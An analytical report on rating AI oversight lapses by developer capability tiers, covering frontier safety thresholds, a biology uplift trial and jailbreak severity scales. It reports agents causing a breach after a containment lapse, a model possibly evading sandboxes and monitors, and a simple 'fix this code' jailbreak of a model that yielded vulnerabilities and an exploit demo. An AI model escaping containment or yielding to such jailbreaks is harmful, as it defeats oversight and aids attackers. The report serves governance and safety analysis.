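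According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a fuller inquiry would examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The breach shows that a model with these abilities can do serious damage after a containment lapse, but until somebody answers those questions, it gives little idea of how often such a model would. Whether the breach also showed that the internal model belonged in a higher tier is a separate question.

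### Novices in a biology laboratory

In all of these cases, the agents could act on their targets directly. But someone who wants to make a biological weapon with a model's help still has to do the laboratory work. In a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, 5.2 percent of those who had help from AI models completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who didn't.

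If the two groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The trial found no sign that the models helped, but with so few successes it could easily have missed an effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by four-fifths or nearly tripling them.

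The result counts against assuming that *c* is large for a biology lapse just because a model answers questions well. It is weaker evidence about the premise itself. The participants used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones, and a lack of measurable help from those models doesn't rule out substantial help from their successors. The trial also compared AI with no AI, whereas the premise concerns the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one. Testing the premise would take at least two groups using models from different tiers, and far more than 153 people if only about one in seventeen finishes.

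## Whether developers' thresholds mark steps in consequence

The second premise is that developers' tiers track the rise in expected harm, so the line between two tiers marks a real difference in danger. Without that difference, a trial that gave novices models from the two tiers would not test the first premise. Each developer drew these lines for its own models, in a safety policy it wrote itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds.

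OpenAI's scale is the easiest to examine because the company often announces where it places its models. The scale has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three domains. The definitions below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Domain and level | What the model can do | Harm OpenAI associates with it | Example models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give meaningful help to someone with basic relevant training in making a known biological or chemical threat | More frequent terror attacks with known agents | ChatGPT agent (July 2025, as a precaution) |
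| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological agent through connected equipment with no human help | Possibly millions of deaths | – |
| Cyberattack, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Many more attacks of existing kinds | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026, as a precaution), GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
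| Cyberattack, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber |
| AI self-improvement, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | AI progress may begin to speed up | – |
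| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | New dangers arise faster than the company can find and contain them | – |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the level for Sol, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (November 2026) gives the levels for the two Cyber models. OpenAI was therefore still using the scale in November, although it had announced in August that it would revise the framework.

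Anthropic's thresholds have changed more. Version 2.2 of its policy, which METR quotes, had two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic has since replaced these with CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. Version 2.2 also had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the upper one if it could bring two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

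Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, from 2025, it traces the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum abilities the model would need. The levels cover misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. A model reaches the lowest level for weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The cyberattack level has much the same wording.

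### Thresholds as triggers for safeguards

Developers wrote these thresholds to decide when they must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High and Critical as levels that "map to specific operational commitments". A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. A threshold like this has to come early enough for the developer to act, but it doesn't have to be proportional to the harm.

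The High level for AI self-improvement is the clearest example of a threshold that isn't based on consequences. OpenAI describes it as a milestone by which the company should have made enough progress on safety research and security to be ready for Critical, and mentions no victims or damage. An inspector who assumed that High meant the same in every domain would rate this preparation milestone as severely as help in making a weapon.

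OpenAI also separates its two levels by novelty. A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm more dangerous, and a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. New routes aren't always worse, since a known pathogen could kill more people than a novel one. In biology, though, Critical capabilities are probably worse than High ones, because OpenAI expects their spread to put millions of lives at risk.

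OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, found no explicit link between this definition and OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI describes each threshold as a "meaningful" increase in the risk of severe harm, but doesn't give the risk before or after the increase. If the company had written that crossing High raises the yearly chance of such an event from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, an inspector could have used the figures to estimate *c* and *H*, the chance and the size of severe harm. At most, an inspector can use the current wording to rank the thresholds.

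All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores involve judgement and reflect only the companies' written commitments, but an inspector who borrows a published tier has only those commitments to rely on.

The lowest threshold in each domain is more likely to mark a step in consequence. OpenAI tracks a domain only if it meets five tests, including that the harm would be severe and that a model could plausibly cause it. Google DeepMind sets its levels at the minimum abilities needed for severe harm. A developer that places a model below the lowest threshold is therefore claiming that the model lacks an ability without which the harm is unlikely. If the claim is true, crossing that threshold is a real step in consequence, in line with the inability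 argument. An inspector can infer much less from this about the difference in consequence between High and Critical.

### How much harm one tier can cover

OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry covers help with both biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that biological threats are potentially more severe, and it relies mainly on biological tests to decide a model's level for the whole category. Suppose one model could help a novice carry out a chemical attack that kills ten people, and another could help a novice cause an outbreak that kills 10,000. Both models would be at High despite the thousandfold difference in deaths. In the NRC's reactor ratings, a thousandfold rise in risk could move a finding from Green to Red, for example from 5 in 10 million to 5 in 10,000.

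The High tier for cyberattack is also broad. It includes both GPT-5.3-Codex, which entered the tier in February 2026, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI required a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations that involve tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the requirement covers models "of Sol capability or higher", a threshold that does not appear in the framework. OpenAI evidently thought that some models within High needed closer monitoring than others, and an inspector rating a lapse in that monitoring would have good reason to make the same distinction.

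The top tier has no upper limit. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical after the model found several unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. GPT-6 Cyber is also at Critical, and CNA reports that it helped OpenAI's researchers develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The two results come from different exercises, so they don't show that GPT-6 Cyber is the more dangerous model. But if a future model found a hundred times as many flaws, it would still be at Critical, and a rating by tier would treat an oversight lapse involving that model the same as an identical lapse involving Astra.

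Tiers this broad can even misorder models by potential harm near a boundary. The most dangerous model at High may be able to do more harm than the least dangerous one at Critical, because the developer sorted them by ability and novelty. An overseer could reduce this problem by looking at test scores within the tier. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative partly so that developers can tell when a model is approaching one, and the same numbers would help an inspector see where in a tier the model lies. But the scores would measure ability, so someone would still have to judge how much more harm a higher score makes possible.

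### The same ability under different labels

An overseer who inspects several companies also has to compare their tiers. The companies' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, most of which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, differ in whom the model helps and what it helps them do.

| Developer | Level | Whom the model helps | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Someone with basic relevant training | A known biological or chemical threat |
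| Microsoft | High | Someone with medium skill, such as a science education | A known threat |
| Microsoft | High | An expert | A novel threat |
| Microsoft | Critical | Someone with low skill | A known threat |
| Microsoft | Critical | An expert | A highly dangerous novel threat |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN-3 | Someone with something like a science degree | Any weapon in the four categories |
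| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN-4 | A moderately resourced state | Its weapons programme, for example through new designs |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios with harm at severe scale |

A model that helped a science graduate make a known weapon would reach High on both OpenAI's and Microsoft's scales. If it could do the same for someone with little skill, it might reach Critical on Microsoft's scale but only High on OpenAI's, where Critical requires a novel threat or a model that can do the laboratory work itself. Whether the two ratings match therefore depends on who counts as having little skill, and two careful inspectors could disagree about that.

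Developers also use the same label for different levels of cyberattack capability. In the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected, Amazon's "Critical" describes a model that helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, which is closer to OpenAI's "High" than to its "Critical". If an overseer gave every "Critical" the same weight, Amazon would receive a harsher rating than OpenAI for the same lapse on an equally capable model. Google DeepMind has only one cyberattack level in the collection, so it has no counterpart to OpenAI's "Critical".

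Even numerical thresholds are difficult to convert between developers. For AI research, OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a fivefold speed-up in producing a new generation of models, while Anthropic's upper threshold in version 2.2 was a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI counts from its own pace in 2024, Anthropic counted from an average over six years, and they measure progress in different ways, so Anthropic's lower number doesn't necessarily mean its threshold was easier to reach.

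When Astra reached Critical, the Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", and that nobody outside the company could say how it compared with other developers' levels. The institute wants a public registry of the models that have crossed significant thresholds, with the evaluations behind each classification. This would give an inspector the evidence for each placement, but someone would still have to write a conversion table, for instance by describing a few reference abilities and deciding where each company's levels fall among them.

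OpenAI has since called for common thresholds, according to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company wants every developer to show at each threshold that its safeguards are adequate before going further. One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Using the same scale everywhere would remove the conversion problem. But perplexity measures general progress and gives little indication of how much harm a model could do in a particular domain, so it would be a worse basis for rating lapses than developers' existing thresholds.

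### Matching the tier to the safeguard

Since developers place a model separately in each domain, the four-factor formula has to be applied to each domain and the results added up:

added risk = Σ *N*<sub>d</sub> × *r*<sub>d</sub> × *c*<sub>d</sub> × *H*<sub>d</sub>

where *d* runs over the domains. If a classifier that blocks biology questions fails, *r* rises for biology and stays at zero for cyberattack, so the cyberattack term drops out. Astra's Critical level in cyberattack then has no bearing on the rating, and the inspector should use its biology tier alone.

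Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use the opposite rule. They assign a system the highest tier indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the domain in which people use it, or its purpose and safety record. This is a sensible way to decide who should have access to a system, because someone with access could use any of its abilities. Applied to the failed biology classifier, the rule would inflate the rating because of an ability that the lapse did not make more accessible.

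Some lapses affect every domain at once. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities, and a general misuse monitor may cover both biology and cyberattack. In these cases the highest tier can be a fair approximation. If the terms for three domains were 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, the largest would make up 91 percent of the total. But an inspector who picks the highest label may not be picking the largest term, since "Critical" in one domain may imply less harm than "High" in another.

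A model's cyberattack tier can also matter when no one is attempting a cyberattack. OpenAI warns that a model rated High for cyberattack capability, if it could also act alone for long periods, might get past the company's sandboxes and monitors and so weaken the company's control of every other risk. An inspector rating a gap in a sandbox should therefore consider the model's cyberattack tier, even if the model was working on biology.

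### When the developer cannot rule a tier out

In a *precautionary classification*, a developer places a model in a higher tier because it cannot rule out that the model belongs there, even though tests have not shown that it does. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology and switched on the matching safeguards. It did the same in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cyberattack. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold.

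This is reasonable for a trigger, because needless safeguards bring some cost and delay, while missing ones could contribute to a disaster. In August 2026, OpenAI also acted before reaching a final decision on Astra, pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

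For an inspector, the difficulty is that one label now covers models with demonstrated abilities and models about which the developer is unsure. Let *q* be the chance that a model really belongs in the higher tier, and suppose that a lapse there would do *s* times as much harm as in the lower one. The expected harm, as a multiple of the lower tier's, is

*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.2 and *s* is 100, this comes to 20.8. Rating the lapse by the lower tier would understate the harm by a factor of 20.8, and rating it by the higher tier would overstate it by a factor of 100/20.8, or 4.8. The higher tier is then the better choice, even though the model probably doesn't belong there. If *s* is only 10, the expected harm is 2.8 times the lower tier's. The lower tier then understates it by a factor of 2.8 and the higher one overstates it by 3.6, so the lower tier is slightly closer. In general,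 the higher tier gives the smaller error in this sense when

*q* > 1 / (√*s* + 1),

which is about 9 percent for a hundredfold step and 24 percent for a tenfold one.

An inspector usually knows neither number. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with a *q* of 2 percent or 60 percent, and developers don't publish the size of the step. The trial of 153 novices, which used models from about the time ChatGPT agent came out, was too small to settle the question for biology. An overseer could at least ask the developer which tests were inconclusive and record in the finding that the tier was precautionary. Overseers would then know which ratings to review if later tests settled the matter.

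### Tiers from the law or from a public body

An overseer who distrusts companies' own scales could use a legal measure instead. The most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10<sup>26</sup>. Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument than phrases such as "meaningful assistance", and an inspector could know a model's training compute before any testing.

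However, compute is a poor guide to danger and has become a worse one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved by using more computing power on each answer. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. It is also disputable which operations should count. Developers generate training data with other models and restart failed runs, and a law would have to specify whether to include those operations.

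A compute threshold also sets only one line for all domains. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the following years to pass whatever threshold lawmakers chose in 2025. Once Sol and Astra are both above the line, compute can't help an inspector decide which of them had the more serious lapse. Toh and Jain suggest using compute to set a model's minimum tier, and a rating rule could do the same where no test results exist.

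The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to what an inspector needs. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on its models' capabilities, and it may also use the models' propensities or estimates of risk. Including propensities would allow a tier to reflect how readily a model attempts harmful acts, which mattered in the hacking exercises. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. But the companies still write the tiers, and the code's minimum requirements don't make them comparable between companies. California's SB 53 has the same limitation, because it requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds but lets them choose the thresholds.

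A public body could write one scale for all developers. Toh and Jain find that developers assign tiers quickly but without verification, and that thresholds set by regulators have authority but are slow and coarse. They prefer an independent body that certifies each placement against published evaluations. Caputo and colleagues think such bodies should also supply information that companies lack about the people who might misuse a model and the defences they would face. Both help determine *c*, so a public scale could track consequence better than a company's own.

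To build the scale, the same researchers suggest that the body estimate the likelihood and severity of harm directly where data allow. They think this could work for cyberattacks, because organisations already report incidents and smaller AI-assisted attacks will probably come before larger ones. Where data are lacking, the body would define tiers through scenarios, with the full disaster at the top and partial versions below it. It would use capability alone only where scenarios also failed. For rating lapses, the scale would again have to describe each model without its safeguards.

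Meta's framework offers a rough example of tiers by outcome, since it separates medium-impact biological and chemical weapons from high-impact ones. This is closer to a measure of consequence than OpenAI's single category of known threats, but the two outcomes also involve different actors. The medium-impact outcome concerns people with low or moderate skill, while the high-impact one concerns highly skilled groups. A high-impact attack would kill more people, but medium-impact attacks could happen more often because more people could attempt them, so it is uncertain which outcome has the greater expected harm.

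A public scale would take years to build and test, and inspectors will have findings to rate before then. In the meantime, an overseer could publish its own short conversion table and rate lapses by what the model can do, whatever level its developer assigns. The overseer could still use the developer's test results, and it could revise the table as it learned more without waiting for companies to rewrite their policies.

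### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing rules for frontier AI on companies rather than models. The rules would apply to a company once it passes some measure of size, such as yearly spending on AI research. They point out that a modern AI system combines models with other software and with computing power at the time of use, so no property of a single model settles how dangerous the system is. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Some risks, such as a thief obtaining research secrets or an employee sabotaging a critical system, have little to do with any one model.

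If overseers applied this idea to ratings and judged a lapse by the size of the company, ten days without a monitor would count the same on a large developer's weakest model as on its strongest. The proposal doesn't require this. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with which companies the law should cover, and they accept that particular requirements may depend on a model's properties. A regulator could use company size to decide whom to inspect and the capability tier to decide how serious a finding is.

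Their approach would also help with models that have no published tier, such as the internal research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach. A law that covered the whole company would let an inspector examine such a model, have someone assess it in each relevant domain, and rate the lapse accordingly. If a lapse exposed several models, the inspector could use the highest tier among them in each domain, including models still in training.

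The theft of a research secret is harder to rate. A stolen training method has no tier because it isn't a model, and the harm depends on what the thief later builds with it. The developer's most capable model gives some idea of what the method can produce, but a thief might fall far short of that model or surpass it, depending on how much computing power they have.

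## What the model can do and what the lapse releases

A tier covers everything a model can do in a domain, but a lapse may let users reach only a small part of it. The third premise, that no other factor in the added-risk formula falls enough to cancel the rise in harm, already failed in the worked example when better safeguards lowered *r*. It can also fail when the lapse releases a smaller share of the model's ability, which the formula includes in *c*, the chance of severe harm once a user gets past the safeguards. If the user gets only what a much weaker model would have provided, *c* is low however capable the model is. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over a case like this, and the public lost access to one of the most capable models in the world for almost three weeks.

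### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had ever put on a model. Without safeguards the two are identical, so they belong in the same tier, which would be a high one for cyberattack. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Scientific American reports that Mozilla's Firefox team used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to identify 271 vulnerabilities in its browser.

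*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Amazon researchers found a *jailbreak* for Fable 5 within days of its release. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* adds that US officials heard that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the officials acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

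On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

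On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first, but only for vetted organisations, which keeps *N* low.

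### How much the jailbreak released

The government said little in public about why it considered the jailbreak serious. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". The administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials also had grounds to worry about what the whole model could do, since Techzine mentions a claim that the National Security Agency had Mythos breaking into classified systems within hours. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That does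 not show whether the department still thought the jailbreak had been dangerous.

Anthropic at first called the lapse a potential narrow jailbreak, supported only by "verbal evidence". After reviewing the Amazon report, the company ran the same tasks on other models. It says that many weaker models found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 matters most because it is openly available. An attacker who failed to get help from Fable could use Kimi instead, and no developer could cut off access, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have their own safeguards.

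If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak's *capability gain*, meaning what it let someone do that other available tools did not, was close to zero, and a rating by tier would be far too high. With the worked example's invented numbers, a lapse on the top model that released only what the low-tier model can do would have a *c* of one in a million, but a rating by tier would put it at one in 1,000.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, because its newest products were off the market until the government reversed its decision. Its post gives no success rates and does not describe how Anthropic prompted the weaker models, which matters because finding a flaw is easier for a model that is pointed to the right piece of code than for one that has to search a whole program. The tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which are a sample of what the technique could find. If there were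 ten of them, all within reach of weaker models, up to 26 percent of the flaws the technique would find could still be beyond those models, even if the ten were a random sample (at 95 percent confidence).

The closest thing to independent confirmation comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read a copy of the jailbreak report that Anthropic gave her. She said Anthropic was not paying her. According to Willison, she concluded that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Techzine's writer thought the jailbreak "minor" at most, but admitted knowing very little about the details. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. None of this confirms the comparison with weaker models, which still rests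 on Anthropic's own testing. On 26 June, CNAS still considered the severity of the jailbreak unresolved.

A jailbreak may not mean that the developer lapsed. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. If so, sound practice can't require a developer to prevent all jailbreaks, and an inspector could record a finding only if the developer had also failed in some other way, such as by ignoring a credible report. The inspector would still have to work out how much of the model's capability the jailbreak had released.

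### Why cautious developers have more harmless bypasses

Fable's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, which Anthropic described in another post after the model returned. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are routine for professional security testers but dangerous in the wrong hands. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find, and benign uses include debugging.

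The classifiers are meant to stop the first two groups, but they also block many requests from the other two. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique only got requests within this margin past the classifiers.

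This creates a problem for rating by tier. Suppose one developer blocks everything that looks remotely like hacking, and another, with an equally capable model, blocks only requests for working attacks. Researchers will find many more ways around the first developer's classifiers because they block more, and most of these bypasses will release nothing of consequence. An overseer who gave every bypass the same high rating would punish the first developer for its caution and give it a reason to block less.

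### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks by what they release. It is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score goes to output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
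- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill in using language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It is highest for a technique that is already public, and zero for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential.

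The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and looks up the level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack that anyone could copy from a common tutorial is CJS-0.

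The factors of added risk multiply, but their scores can be added if each point on an axis stands for a fixed multiple. If each point means a tenfold increase, a jailbreak that scores 2 on one axis and 1 on another is 10² × 10 = 10³ times as serious as the minimum, which matches the sum of its scores, 3. A sum can't represent a factor of zero, though, so without the rule that stops the scoring, a public, easy and versatile technique would get a high score even if it gave attackers nothing new. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Fable jailbreak would be CJS-0 under this rule, however simple the prompt was.

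An assessor may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. According to Anthropic, an assessor might raise it because the jailbreak produced one output that is dangerous in itself (such as a critical unknown flaw in widely used software), has no quick fix, or is worse in combination with other open problems. The ban on lowering the level prevents a developer from bargaining it down after the calculation. The developer would probably bargain over the capability gain score instead, since a zero there ends the assessment.

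The scale doesn't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber objects that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot and jailbreaking a model with access to a company's live systems in the same way are entirely different risks. A capability tier also omits the setting, so an inspector has to record it under either approach. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates.

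### The same output five years later

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw at that time, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a vast number of systems and would have received a severe rating. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output has a capability gain of zero and is rated CJS-0.

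The model's behaviour is identical in both cases, but the *baseline*, the set of tools an attacker could use without the jailbreak, has changed. Scoring by capability gain therefore requires a date, and for an oversight finding it should be the date of the lapse. If an inspector discovered in 2026 that a safeguard had failed for ten days in December 2021, scanners released since then would not affect what an attacker could have done during those ten days.

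### Other scales for jailbreaks

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic's proposal. They overlap, but CNAS adds one that Anthropic lacks.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does it work for? | Breadth, within cyberattack | Universality, within one domain or across several |
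| How much work is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people could get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How long an interaction does it work for? | – | Depth |

*Depth* distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question and answer from one that keeps working while an agent carries out a long task. This matters for attacks that take many steps, because a technique that fails after the first reply can help with only part of the attack. *Unlocks* combines how dangerous the released content is with whether people could get it elsewhere. CNAS doesn't propose adding the scores or stopping at zero.

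The larger difference is who does the rating. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it against models from across the industry. Anthropic ran that comparison itself in June, with its own product at stake. An overseer would have found the result far more useful if a public body had run the comparison.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a first version of a common framework in November 2026. It resembles Anthropic's draft, with four components each scored from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes capability gain as the most important component, acting as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well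 as it could without safeguards. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

A lapse can't release more than the model is able to do, so the tier sets an upper limit on what a lapse could release. The capability gain is how much the lapse did release beyond the baseline. Overseers who know the gain have little need for the tier, but they often don't know the gain.

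### Cases where the tier is the better guide

In the first hours after someone reports a jailbreak, nobody knows how much of the model's capability it releases. On 12 June the government had a report and some alarming claims about the whole model. Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models 18 days later. But an overseer who has to respond on the first day can look up the model's capability tier immediately.

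A small jailbreak may also be the start of a larger one, so a technique that scores low for breadth could score much higher within days. According to CNAS, AISI took hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked for a single exchange, then extended it to long tasks by agents within days. The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of testing.

Suppose a full release of the model's abilities would do a thousand times as much harm as a minor bypass. If there is a 2 percent chance that a new jailbreak amounts to a full release, the expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 1, or about 21 times that of a minor bypass. This is a good reason to give the finding a high provisional rating, based on the tier, and to test the jailbreak urgently. It is a weaker reason for the most drastic response, because that does harm too. Scientific American points out that defenders use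 the same models to fix flaws before attackers find them, and withdrawing Fable and Mythos took that help away from everyone. A provisional rating should also have an expiry date, so that an overseer doesn't leave it in place after the test results arrive.

Some lapses do release everything the model can do. Thieves who steal a model's weights leave the developer's classifiers and monitors behind, and they can train away the model's own refusals. Anthropic showed how little protection those refusals give in tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI whose weights anyone can download. The released version refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, but a modified version refused only 6 percent of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. When weights are stolen, the tier describes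 what the thieves have, and narrower measures of what got out add nothing.

The two products that Anthropic launched on 9 June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, use the same model. If the company had mistakenly given the whole public access to Mythos 5, anyone could have used most of the model's hacking ability. The Amazon jailbreak of Fable 5 produced only a few bug reports and one demonstration. A rating based on tier alone would be the same for both lapses.

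### When the baseline rises

Measuring against whatever attackers can already get can make growing danger look normal. GLM-5.3 shows how fast the baseline can move. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, and Mythos did so in 56 of 410. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos in 6 percent, while two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and was campaigning for regulation at the time, but it also cites a September CAISI report that put GLM-5.3 at a similar level to Mythos for automating exploits.

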